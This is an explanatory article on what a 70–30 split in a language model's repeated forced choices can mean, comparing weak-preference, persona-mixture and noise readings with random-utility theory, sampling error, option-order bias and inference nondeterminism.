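# What a 70–30 split in a language model's choices means: weak preference, a mixture of personas, or noise

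## Where does the randomness in a model's choices come from, and what could a 70–30 split mean?

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers have begun to study what these models prefer, using methods that economists and psychologists developed for people. They ask a model to choose between two options, repeat the question many times and count the answers. The answers often differ. A model may pick one option in 70% of runs and the other in 30%, and researchers then have to decide what they can infer from this split about the model's values.

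A 70–30 split could reflect a weak preference, a mix of characters that each choose firmly, or noise. The difference is easier to see after knowing a little about how a model arrives at an answer.

### From prompt to answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the prompt "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 44% to "all" as the next token, 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that". A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

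The probabilities come from raw scores called logits. The network computes one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that every token gets a positive share and the shares add up to one. The economists Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the rule as

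P(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / Σ exp(u(j)/T)

where u(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. When one divides the probability of one token by that of another, the sum cancels and only the gap between the two logits matters. Suppose that T is 1, that the token "A" has a logit of 5.00 and "B" one of 4.15, and that every other token is very improbable. "A" is then exp(0.85), or about 2.3, times as probable as "B", which is a 70–30 split. The gap of 0.85 is the log-odds of the split, the natural logarithm of 70/30. A temperature below 1 would sharpen the split and one above 1 would flatten it.

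For the same prompt, the network computes the same logits each time, apart from small numerical differences, but the program's random draw of a token varies. At temperature 0 the program skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest logit, so most of the variation should disappear. For this reason, *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, left out Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had answered at temperature 0, when measuring run-to-run variation. It measured this variation only in GPT-5-mini, whose interface fixes the temperature at 1.

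Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models can return different texts even at temperature 0. The main cause, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, is that server load varies, which changes how many requests the server processes together. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* lists the number and version of the graphics processors as further causes. The effect is largest in models that reason at length, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. At temperature 1, random sampling alone can produce a 70–30 split, without any of these causes.

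### The forced-choice procedure

A forced choice is a question that allows only two answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a template that later studies have copied. The prompt contains two short descriptions of the world, labelled Option A and Option B, the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B". The descriptions came from a list of 500, which ranged from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. Most of the experiments sampled ten responses to each prompt at temperature 1.

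*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied a close variant of this method to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Autenrieth wrote 144 classroom scenarios, formed all 10,296 possible pairs and asked the model about each pair ten times, for a total of 102,960 calls. He treated the share of the ten answers that chose a scenario as the probability that GPT-5.1 prefers it.

Each run normally starts in a new conversation that contains nothing from earlier runs. If the model could see its earlier answers, it might repeat them for consistency or switch for variety, and the runs would no longer be independent draws. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), an experiment on whether models can randomise in simple games, starts a new conversation for each decision in its main game and keeps the sampling settings fixed. In a separate task, it shows the model a record of its previous choices to test how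 the record affects its next ones.

Researchers also swap the order of the two options, because many models favor a particular letter or whichever option comes first. Autenrieth ran five of his ten repetitions in each order. A model that always answers "A" will then split 50–50 between the options. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used both orders, along with four wordings of the instructions and randomly chosen letters as labels. From here on, "A" in quotation marks means the letter, and A without them means the option, wherever it appears in the prompt.

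Some answers fit neither option. Chawla and colleagues discard them, whereas *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts each one as half a vote for each option. The two rules can give slightly different splits. If 63 of 100 runs go to A, 27 to B and 10 to neither, discarding the 10 gives 70–30 and splitting them gives 68–32. Such answers are not always rare. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the permitted letters.

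The two-option format also hides indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer moral dilemmas with "Equal" or "Depends" as well as the two actions, and reported how often they chose those answers. When only the two actions are allowed, a model that would have answered "Equal" or "Depends" has to choose an action instead.

Some studies let the model reason before it answers. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) put the question from *Utility Engineering* in two forms, one that asks for only a letter and one that asks the model to reason in writing and finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". When the model gives only a letter, each answer comes from a single random draw. When it reasons first, every token of the reasoning is also a draw, and the final letter may be close to certain before the model writes it. A 70–30 split could then mean that the model argued for A in 70 of 100 runs and for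 B in the other 30.

### Three small models that each give 70–30

Suppose a language model has to choose between a kayak (A) and a horse (B) many times, with each option listed first in half the runs, and it picks the kayak 70% of the time. The example is invented, but each of the following models of its choices reproduces the 70–30 split exactly.

On the weak-preference reading, the model has one fixed utility for each option, a number that is higher for more preferred things, and the two numbers lie close together. Each run adds a random amount to both, and the option with the higher total wins. Economists call this a random-utility model. If the random amounts follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the log-odds of the choice equal the gap between the two utilities, which is the Bradley–Terry model:

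P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.85)) = 0.70

Buchanan and Foster show that the softmax rule has exactly this form, with the logits as the utilities and the temperature as the size of the random term. This follows from the formula and doesn't establish whether the logits behave like stable preferences when the prompt changes, which they test by experiment. Mazeika and colleagues instead draw the utilities from normal distributions, which makes their model Thurstonian. In that model, a 70–30 split means that the gap between the two options' average utilities is about 0.52 times the standard deviation of the difference between their utilities.

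The mixture reading relies on the idea of a persona, a character with its own traits and preferences that a model can write as. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the helpful Assistant that users talk to as one such character. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B fifteen persona prompts and fitted a separate set of utilities to its choices under each.

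The prompt in the kayak example names no persona, but on the mixture-of-personas reading the model adopts one anyway. In 70% of runs it would adopt a persona that always chooses the kayak, and in the other 30% one that always chooses the horse.

P(A) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70

Each of the two personas always makes the same choice, so all the variation comes from which one is active. Chawla and colleagues fit a less strict version to real data, in which each component of the mixture has its own scores for all the items and its choices can vary between items with similar scores. They use the mixture to describe the choices as if several orderings produced them, and make no claim about the network's internal mechanism.

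Noise can produce the same figure through lapses, which are answers that a model gives without regard to what the options are. Let the model flip a fair coin in 60% of runs and take the kayak in the other 40%:

P(A) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70

The coin flips give 30 points to each side. The excess over 50–50 is all that depends on the kayak and the horse. Chawla and colleagues include a coin-flip term of this kind because models often refuse to choose between two options, especially in hard ethical cases, and may state that they are picking at random. In their notation

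P(A) = α/2 + (1 − α) × σ(gap)

where α is the share of coin flips and σ(gap) is the Bradley–Terry probability from above. The kayak example has α = 0.6 and a gap so large that σ(gap) is practically 1. With α = 0 and a gap of 0.85, the same formula returns the weak preference. Their full model gives every component of a mixture its own α, so it allows all three sources of variation at once, and a real split could easily have more than one of them behind it.

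A model with no preference can also produce a 70–30 split by chance. If its true probability of choosing the kayak is 0.5, it will choose the kayak at least seven times in ten runs about 17% of the time. A single 7–3 result is therefore weak evidence of a preference at ten runs per pair, the number that Mazeika and colleagues and Autenrieth used. With a hundred independent runs, the chance that an indifferent model would choose the kayak seventy or more times is only about 1 in 25,000.

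### What hangs on the reading

A report that the model "weakly values" the kayak is accurate if the split comes from one small utility gap. If it comes from two personas with opposing firm preferences, an accurate report would give both preferences and the share of runs in which each appears. If it comes from lapses, the preference may be strong, and the 70% mostly measures how often the options affected the answer. If the model is indifferent and the split arose by chance, the only thing to report is that more runs are needed.

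The choice of statistical model often determines in advance that a 70–30 split will be described as a weak preference. The Thurstonian models that Mazeika and colleagues and Autenrieth fit have no term for a second persona or a coin flip. They represent a 70% share as a gap between average utilities that is small relative to the spread, whatever process produced the share. Both studies check how well the fitted utilities match the language model's choices across many pairs, and Autenrieth concludes from such fits that GPT-5.1 takes coherent positions on questions that divide human experts.

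As Chawla and colleagues point out, a user receives one sampled response, not these averages. Under all three readings, that response favours the horse 30% of the time, so the user can't tell the readings apart from the first answer. The difference appears over the next few questions, leaving aside any influence from earlier answers in the conversation. With a weak preference, each new answer is a fresh draw around the same utilities, and the user will mostly get the majority choice. With a persona that lasts through the conversation, a user who got the horse is talking to the minority persona and will keep getting its choices. In the lapse example, the horse can only have come from a coin flip, so the user learns nothing from that answer about what the model favours.

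The readings also differ in what they predict when the question is reworded. If the split reflects a utility gap between the options, a new wording that leaves the options unchanged should give roughly 70–30 again. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts untested choices. If the horse beats a bicycle by 0.85 as well, the kayak should beat the bicycle by about 1.69, or 84–16. If the split comes from a mixture of personas, it carries over only to the extent that the new prompt elicits the same personas in the same shares. In half of their joke-rating prompts, Chawla and colleagues told the model that it was a comedian. If an instruction like that raised the kayak persona's share from 70% to 95%, the split would become 95–5 even though neither persona's preference had changed. And if a clearer question cut the coin flips from 60% of runs to 20%, the kayak's share would rise to 90%, which a researcher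 who saw only the two splits could mistake for a much stronger preference.

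## Why can a single choice frequency not tell the three readings apart?

People also choose inconsistently. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak wrote that a person does not always make the same choice from the same options, even when the circumstances seem the same in every relevant respect. They complained that most economic theory ignored this. Economists and psychologists have since built a theory of random human choice, which explains why a 70–30 split alone can't settle which reading is right.

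With two options, a chooser can only rank the kayak above the horse or the horse above the kayak. A mixture of 70% firm kayak-choosers and 30% firm horse-choosers therefore fits a 70–30 split perfectly, whatever process produced it. Any other split would fit a mixture with different proportions, so data on one pair can't count against the mixture reading. Much of this remains true even when there are many options and a researcher knows the choice frequencies for all of them.

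### Random utilities and random rankings

In its most general form, a random-utility model lets the utilities vary from one choice to the next with almost any distribution, and the utilities of two options can rise and fall together. The model only requires that ties have zero probability and that the distribution stays the same whichever options are on offer.

A random-ranking model gives a probability to every complete ordering of the options from best to worst, and has no utilities. On each occasion the chooser draws one ordering and takes the available option ranked highest in it. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018), a later paper on testing such models, describes the chooser as drawing a "choice type" that then makes all its choices without randomness.

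Block and Marschak (1959) showed in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* that choice probabilities have a random-utility representation exactly when a probability distribution over complete rankings can produce them. This statement of their result follows the summary by Colonius (2020) in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*.

Saito (2019), in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*, gives a short proof that random utilities and random rankings can produce the same choice probabilities. Suppose a chooser draws utilities of 2.1 for the kayak, 1.9 for the horse and 0.3 for a bicycle. Only their order affects the choice, so a draw of 50, 3 and −8 would lead to the same choices. Adding up the probabilities of all the draws that share an order gives the probability of that ranking. Rankings can be converted back into utilities by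 assigning 3, 2 and 1 to the first, second and third options in each ranking and keeping the ranking's probability.

In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, the kayak beats the horse 70–30, the horse beats the bicycle 70–30 and the kayak beats the bicycle 84–16, with independent Gumbel noise on each utility. When all three are on offer, their chances of coming first are in the ratio 49:21:9, so the kayak comes first in 49/79, or 62%, of draws. The horse comes second in 70% of those draws, so the ranking kayak, horse, bicycle has a probability of 43.4%. The "weak preference" column below gives the probability of each ranking, calculated in the same way. The other two columns show invented alternatives.

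| Ranking, best first | Weak preference | Four firm types | Firm preference with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak, horse, bicycle | 43.4% | 55.5% | 50% |
| Kayak, bicycle, horse | 18.6% | 14.5% | 10% |
| Horse, kayak, bicycle | 22.5% | 14.5% | 10% |
| Horse, bicycle, kayak | 4.1% | 0% | 10% |
| Bicycle, kayak, horse | 8.0% | 0% | 10% |
| Bicycle, horse, kayak | 3.4% | 15.5% | 10% |

The frequencies in the "weak preference" column could come from one chooser with three fixed utilities, small gaps between them and some noise. They could also come from a population of choosers who each always follow one of six different rankings. Both descriptions imply the same frequency for every question about these options, including the one that offers all three. More runs would measure the frequencies more precisely but would not show which description is correct.

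Coin flips can also be described this way, since Border (2007), in *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality*, shows that a chooser who splits 50–50 on every pair behaves like one who draws each of the six rankings with probability 1/6. The last column applies this to the lapse example, where the firm order is kayak, horse, bicycle. The 60% of runs with coin flips are divided evenly among the six rankings, and the other 40% are assigned to the firm one.

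These equivalences concern frequencies and do not establish what happens inside the chooser. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, notes that economists interpret a distribution over preferences as describing either one person whose preference varies with some unobserved state or a population of people whose preferences differ, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

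### What a full set of frequencies can rule out

Several pairs together can rule out explanations, although one pair alone cannot. Block and Marschak found a set of inequalities that the frequencies of every random-utility model satisfy, and the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that any frequencies satisfying them come from such a model. Saito reports that Barberà and Pattanaik rediscovered this result in economics in 1986 without knowing of Falmagne's work, and that Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter reached a different characterisation in the 1970s, published in 1990. *Revealed stochastic preference* (McFadden, 2005) later brought the two solutions together.

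With three options, the Block–Marschak inequalities require that adding an option never raise another option's share. In the "weak preference" column, the kayak is chosen 70% of the time against the horse alone and 62% of the time when the bicycle is also offered. The 8-point drop comes from the draws that rank the bicycle first, the kayak second and the horse third, and the table gives that ranking a probability of 8.0%. If adding the bicycle had raised the kayak's share, that ranking would need a negative probability.

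McFadden and Richter's condition requires that the observed probabilities of any list of choices add up to no more than the largest number of those choices that a single ranking could make. For example, a single ranking can make at most two of the choices "kayak over horse", "horse over bicycle" and "bicycle over kayak", so their probabilities can add up to at most 2. If the kayak beats the horse 70% of the time and the horse beats the bicycle 70% of the time, the bicycle can beat the kayak at most 60% of the time. Border points out that a computer can check all such conditions at once by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints.

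The three readings therefore make different predictions about how often the language model will choose the kayak over the bicycle when the other two pairs each split 70–30. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 84%. A firm order with coin flips in 60% of runs predicts 70%, because the flips affect every pair equally. An unrestricted mixture of firm rankings allows anything from 40% to 100%. A result of 84% would count against this coin-flip model, and 70% would count against Bradley–Terry, but a mixture could match either. Only a cycle strong enough to push the result below 40% would rule out every mixture.

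The mixture is hard to rule out because it can be adjusted in so many ways. Even when all three pairs come out as Bradley–Terry predicts, the "four firm types" column fits them as well as the "weak preference" column does. When all three options are offered together, the kayak, horse and bicycle get 62%, 27% and 11% under weak preference, but 70%, 14.5% and 15.5% with the four types. A researcher who found the four-type figures could reject Bradley–Terry. The weak-preference figures would rule out those four types, but not the mixture of six rankings in the "weak preference" column.

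### Random preference, utility plus noise and trembles

To test explanations of why people choose inconsistently, economists needed narrower models than "some distribution over rankings". They mostly studied choices between gambles, and three competing models became standard.

In the random-preference model, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden worked on, the chooser has a set of possible preferences, such as different degrees of caution about risk. For each choice, the chooser draws one of these preferences and follows it without error. This model is the most similar to the persona mixture, although a persona might last through a whole conversation rather than a single choice.

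In the utility-plus-noise model, the chooser has one preference and makes errors in judging how good each option is. Economists often call it the Fechner model, after Gustav Fechner, who studied in the nineteenth century how people judge differences between weights and other stimuli. John Hey and Chris Orme applied it to gambles. The chance of choosing A depends on the utility gap relative to the size of the noise:

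P(A) = F((U(A) − U(B)) / s)

where s is the size of the noise and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gap is zero. With the logistic curve for F, this is the Bradley–Terry model, the weak-preference reading.

David Harless and Colin Camerer used a constant-error model, in which the chooser has one firm preference but fails to act on it with a probability that is the same for easy and hard questions. If the chooser fails by flipping a coin, then flipping it in 60% of choices leads it to pick the option it doesn't prefer in 30% of them, as in the lapse example.

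### When one option is better in every respect

The three models differ most clearly on choices that ought to be obvious. Suppose the options are a kayak with a paddle and the same kayak without one, and nobody prefers the one without. Economists say the kayak with the paddle dominates the other.

Under random preference, every type in the mixture prefers a kayak with a paddle to one without, including the types that prefer horses to kayaks. The split on this pair is therefore 100–0, even though the same mixture splits 70–30 on the kayak and the horse.

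Under utility plus noise, how often the kayak without a paddle is chosen over the same kayak with one depends on how much the paddle is worth. If the noise turns a utility gap of 0.85 into a 70–30 split, the kayak without the paddle should get 4.7% of choices when the paddle adds 3 to the utility, and 47.5% when it adds only 0.1. The second figure is hard to believe, since a small advantage is still easy to see when everything else is identical.

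A chooser who trembles picks the worse option at the same rate no matter how much better the other option is. The table compares the three models, each set to produce a 70–30 split between the kayak and the horse.

| What the paddle adds to utility | Random preference | Utility plus noise | Tremble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 47.5% | 30% |
| 3 | 0% | 4.7% | 30% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.7% | 30% |

*Share of choices that go to the kayak without the paddle*

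The dominated-option test can separate the models because random preference adds an assumption about which preferences are possible. Random utilities and random rankings are equivalent, so a mixture of rankings can also produce bad choices 4.7% of the time, but only if it includes rankings that place the kayak without the paddle above the kayak with it. Random preference excludes these rankings because no sensible person would hold them. Lin similarly assumes that, for gambles, every possible preference favours better chances of more money.

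### What happened when economists tested people

Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, compared the three models' predictions with people's choices. Participants answered each decision problem twice, which showed how often they reversed themselves. The constant-tremble model, which implies the same reversal rate for close choices and easy ones, generally did poorly. The utility-plus-noise model predicted more choices of dominated options than participants made. The random-preference model came closer, predicting none when participants made a few.

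These failures suggest combining the models. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, fitted various combinations to data from two samples of 46 people, who each answered 90 questions about pairs of gambles. They also varied the theory of how people value gambles. The best fit combined random preference, a tremble and rank-dependent theory, in which the weight a person gives a prize depends on its rank among the possible prizes. The trembles became less frequent as people gained experience with the task.

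Among 92 people choosing between gambles, a small tremble accounted for the occasional bad choice that random preference can't explain, and random preference accounted for most of the remaining variation. Chawla and colleagues similarly model a language model's choices as a combination of several preference orderings and coin flips. The human results give no reason to expect the same balance of causes in a language model, but they do show that data can favor one combination over another when researchers choose suitable questions.

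The dominated-option test also has a weakness. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, offered people two gambles:

- a 5% chance of $6, a 3% chance of $91 and a 92% chance of $99
- a 2% chance of $6, a 3% chance of $8 and a 95% chance of $99

Most people chose the gamble with the $91 prize, although the one with the $8 prize dominates it. Both give a 95% chance of at least $91, but the second gives a better chance of $99 (95% against 92%) and of at least $8 (98% against 95%).

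None of the three models can explain a majority choosing the worse gamble if the underlying preference respects dominance. Random preference predicts that the worse gamble is never chosen, and both utility plus noise and coin-flip trembles predict that it is chosen less than half the time. The participants apparently didn't notice that one gamble was better in every respect. Choosing a dominated option is therefore evidence of noise only when the chooser can easily see the dominance, as with the paddle.

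### Data that break the tie

#### Graded changes to an option

Changing one option in small steps can reveal a whole distribution of preferences. Lin uses this method to prove a result that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2006. The result is that choice frequencies determine the mixture uniquely if every preference in it follows expected utility theory, in which a gamble's value is the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities.

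A gamble gives equal chances of $0, $50 and $100. If the utility of $0 is set to 0 and that of $100 to 1, a person's attitude to risk is described by one number, the utility *u* of $50. People are then offered a swap that raises the chance of $50 by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of $100 by 6 points and that of $0 by 4. The swap adds 0.10 × *u* to the value of the gamble and subtracts 0.06, so a person accepts it if *u* is above 0.6 and keeps the original gamble if *u* is below 0.6. The share of people who keep the original is therefore the share with *u* below 0.6. Varying the number of points taken from $100 moves this threshold and traces out the whole distribution of *u*.

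The same procedure can distinguish the three models. Suppose that under random preference, 70% of choices come from a type with *u* = 0.4 and 30% from a type with *u* = 0.8. Under the other two models, the chooser always has *u* = 0.4, and the noise level or tremble rate is set to give a 70–30 split at the swap just described. The models predict the following shares for keeping the original gamble.

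| Change in the chances of $50 / $100 / $0, in points | Random preference | Utility plus noise | Tremble |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 / −6 / −4 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| +10 / −2 / −8 | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| +10 / −9 / −1 | 100% | 89% | 70% |
| +5 / −3 / −2 | 70% | 60% | 70% |

The question in the top row can't distinguish the models by itself, but the four rows together can. With random preference, the share rises in steps, one for each type. With trembles, it rises in a single step from 30% to 70% and never goes outside that range. With utility plus noise, it follows a smooth curve. This is also the only model in which halving the swap changes the share, because the utility gap shrinks while the noise stays the same.

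A researcher can infer a unique mixture from the shares only by assuming the right kind of preferences. Lin shows that the mixture is still unique when people also dislike disappointing outcomes, as in Gul's 1991 model. Under weighted expected utility, another modest extension of the standard theory, the mixture may not be unique if there are four or more prizes.

#### Linked choices

When the options have no such structure, different mixtures can produce identical frequencies for every question. Lin credits Peter Fishburn with demonstrating this in 1998. Suppose the choosers rank four prizes, a kayak, a horse, a piano and a violin. In one mixture, half rank them kayak, horse, piano, violin, and the other half rank them horse, kayak, violin, piano. In another, half rank them kayak, horse, violin, piano, and the other half rank them horse, kayak, piano, violin. Both mixtures split 50–50 between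 the kayak and the horse and between the piano and the violin, and their choice frequencies also match for every other set of these prizes.

The mixtures differ in which choices go together. In the first, everyone who takes the kayak over the horse also takes the piano over the violin, whereas in the second they all take the violin. A researcher can tell the mixtures apart by asking both questions under the same ranking and recording the answers as a pair. If the chooser drew a new ranking for each question, or if independent noise caused both splits, a chooser who took the kayak would take the piano half the time.

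*Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) makes the general point that joint choices can identify preferences where separate choice frequencies can't. If the possible preferences are suitably restricted, joint choices from a few sets of options are enough.

#### Repeated answers from the same chooser

If a hundred people each answer once and split 70–30, 70 of them might always choose the kayak and 30 always the horse, or each of them might choose the kayak with probability 0.7. If everyone were asked again, they would all repeat their answers in the first case, but only about 58% would in the second (0.7² + 0.3²), assuming each person's two answers were independent. That 58% would be the same whether the randomness came from noisy utilities, trembles or a preference drawn afresh for each question, so telling those causes apart would still require linked choices, graded changes or dominated options.

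## How much of a split is sampling error, option order or carelessness?

Part of a 70–30 split may have little to do with what the options are. The researcher may have collected too few answers, the model may favor whichever option comes first, or it may sometimes answer without regard to either option. The researcher can measure much of this before interpreting the rest of the split.

### Ten runs for one pair

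A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of experiments. If a model chooses the kayak in 7 of 10 independent runs, the interval for its true probability of doing so is about 40–89%. With 70 of 100 runs, the interval narrows to about 60–78%, which no longer includes 50%.

Ten runs are also often too few to detect a real preference. At the usual 5% level, at least nine answers must agree to rule out a 50–50 split. A model that truly splits 70–30 in favor of the kayak will choose it nine or ten times in only 15% of such experiments. With 50 runs, the chance of detecting the same preference rises to nearly 80%.

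False alarms add up over many pairs. Among 1,000 pairs between which a model is indifferent, about 340 will split 7–3 or more unevenly.

### What a fit across many pairs repairs

Autenrieth ran each of his 10,296 pairs of classroom scenarios ten times. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer in all ten runs for 7,606 pairs, split 5–5 on 1,018 and split unevenly on the other 1,672. Ten runs are enough to show a preference in the unanimous pairs, where the 95% confidence interval is about 72–100%, but not in most of the unevenly split pairs.

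Fitting one set of utilities to all the pairs reduces the sampling error. Each scenario appears in 143 pairs, so 1,430 answers help determine its place on the utility scale. If two scenarios split 7–3 against each other, their results against the other 142 scenarios give a much more precise estimate of the gap between them than those ten answers alone. This works only if the model's choices follow a single scale.

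Autenrieth's checks on that assumption mostly concern easy pairs. The fitted utilities correctly predict the more frequent choice in 92.79% of pairs and miss 742. If all the misses were among the 2,690 pairs without a unanimous answer, the utilities would be right on only 72% of those. This accuracy figure also ignores the size of the split, so a prediction of 55% counts as correct for a pair that split 95–5.

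He also found only 22 cycles in 10,000 sets of three scenarios, whereas random answers would produce cycles in about a quarter of them, so GPT-5.1's answers are far from random overall. But this doesn't rule out random answers to close questions, because sets with large utility gaps would almost never produce cycles anyway.

Pooling doesn't entirely remove the effect of sample size. When Mazeika and colleagues varied their settings, GPT-4o's average utilities changed more with the number of runs per prompt than with the temperature. Pooling also doesn't remove a bias that affects every pair in the same way, such as a preference for the first option.

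### Differences that remain at temperature 0

Server load can change a model's answers even at temperature 0 because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

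*LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same prompt can produce slightly different logits because graphics processors divide long sums differently depending on how many requests are in a batch. Rounding alone would not cause this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which other requests are in their batch.

Rounding differences have little effect on a one-letter answer at temperature 1. If rounding changed the logit gap by 0.01, a 70% share would change by about 0.2 percentage points. At temperature 0, the same change could reverse the answer if the logits for "A" and "B" were almost equal. A 70–30 split in one-letter answers at temperature 0 therefore suggests that the two logits are nearly equal, and the 70% partly depends on how busy the server was.

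Developers can prevent much of this variation with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines released such routines, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software for running language models has begun to adopt them. According to *DiFR* (2025), the routines guarantee identical results only if the model, software and type of processor also stay the same. A researcher who uses a commercial model usually can't check whether these stay the same, but can repeat some prompts at temperature 0 and count how often the answer changes.

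### How option order produces a split

Suppose a model always chooses the kayak when it comes first and chooses it 40% of the time when it comes second. If each order makes up half the runs, the model chooses the kayak 70% of the time overall, the same as a model that chooses it 70% of the time in each order.

| Kayak's share when it comes first | Kayak's share when it comes second | Pooled share | One process that fits |
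|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | Weak preference, or a firm one with coin flips |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | Preference for the kayak and a pull toward the first option |
| 100% | 40% | 70% | Firm preference in 40% of runs, first option in the other 60% |
| 40% | 100% | 70% | Firm preference in 40% of runs, last option in the other 60% |

In the third row, as in the earlier lapse example, the model ignores what the options are in 60% of runs, but in those runs it takes the first option instead of choosing at random. Reporting the results for each order separately distinguishes these cases without extra runs.

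Using both orders equally often stops a habit of picking the first option from favoring either option, but it can make a preference look weaker. Suppose the model picks the kayak 99% of the time when it comes first and 41% when it comes second. The pooled share is 70%. If coming first adds a fixed amount to an option's log-odds, averaging the two log-odds removes that effect and gives the kayak a share of 89%.

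Autenrieth's results show signs of such a habit. Ten coin flips land 5–5 about a quarter of the time. If all 1,018 ties had come from coin flips, there should also have been about 3,100 uneven splits, but there were only 1,672. In several hundred of the tied pairs, the order of the options must have largely determined the answer.

The usual prompt always labels the first option "A", so swapping the options doesn't show whether the model favors the letter or the position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites experiments in which the letter mattered more than the position, and notes that researchers disagree about which direction the bias usually takes. Chawla and colleagues chose the letters at random, which helps to separate the two effects.

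A correction for option order measured on one kind of question may not work on another. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how readily models give way to users, GPT-5-mini favored the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer freely. It favored the last option by 23.3 points in yes-or-no questions and by 12.9 points in forced choices. The effect of order also depends on the content of the question. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options and found that the effect was concentrated at certain time horizons. For Claude models, it was largest at 20 to 50 years.

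### PriceBench: models that book the first hotel

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) tested whether language models respond to the options at all. He asked 28 models from eight providers to book a hotel room in New York, using details from 179 real hotels. Half of the 3,600 tasks offered two hotels and half offered three. A hotel's price, review score and some other details changed each time it appeared. He gave every model each task with the hotels in two orders, and the models answered with a letter at temperature 0.

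For the two-hotel tasks, Kireyev fitted a model in which the log-odds of choosing the first hotel depend on the differences between the hotels, plus a constant for any bias toward the first option. Because the hotels swap places, the constant can account for a consistent bias without distorting the estimated weights for price and quality.

Five models chose the earlier-listed hotel so often that Kireyev called them position-locked. He tested them again at temperature 0.7 to check whether temperature 0 had caused this. The table shows the results for the two-hotel tasks. Its last column shows how well the fitted model explains the choices, with zero meaning that the hotels' details don't help at all.

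| Model | First hotel chosen, temperature 0 | First hotel chosen, temperature 0.7 | Fit at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 0.001 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.9% | 98.9% | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.3% | 89.2% | 0.040 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.6% | 91.4% | 0.037 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 97.8% | 52.2% | 0.031 |

Four of the five models kept their habit. Qwen3 0.6B lost most of it, but its choices still had little to do with the hotels. The fit was 0.114 and 0.280 for two models that did respond to the options. The higher temperature added noise to the habit without revealing a usable preference. A researcher who looked only at the 52.2% could have wrongly concluded that Qwen3 0.6B was now weighing the options.

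The two Llama models with 8 billion parameters responded slightly to price, so saying they had "no preference" would overstate it. Kireyev excluded them because that response was much weaker than the habit.

The other 23 models favored a position less strongly. Mistral-Nemo 12B chose the hotel listed earlier 80.7% of the time, while the Qwen3 models in this group did so about 20% of the time. More capable models generally chose more consistently, but capability didn't predict what they preferred. Kireyev estimated how much extra each model would pay for one more point of review score on a $250 room by dividing its weight on reviews by its weight on price, which cancels out how consistently the model chooses. The estimates ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini.

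A range this wide could be a sampling error, so Kireyev repeated the analysis 500 times with randomly redrawn sets of hotel pairs. The highest value was about 16 times the lowest, with a 95% interval of 12 to 24 times. The values depended much more on the form of the question than on which pairs were drawn. When Phi-4 Mini reasoned before answering, its value fell from $1,020 to $147.

The models made these choices at temperature 0, so random sampling can't explain the inconsistent ones. A model with a poor fit may give the same answer every time a task is repeated and still respond erratically to small changes in the hotels.

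### Does an order effect mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use "always pick A" to express indifference when the prompt forces them to choose. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns an "always A" pattern into a 50–50 split, and across many models it made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices.

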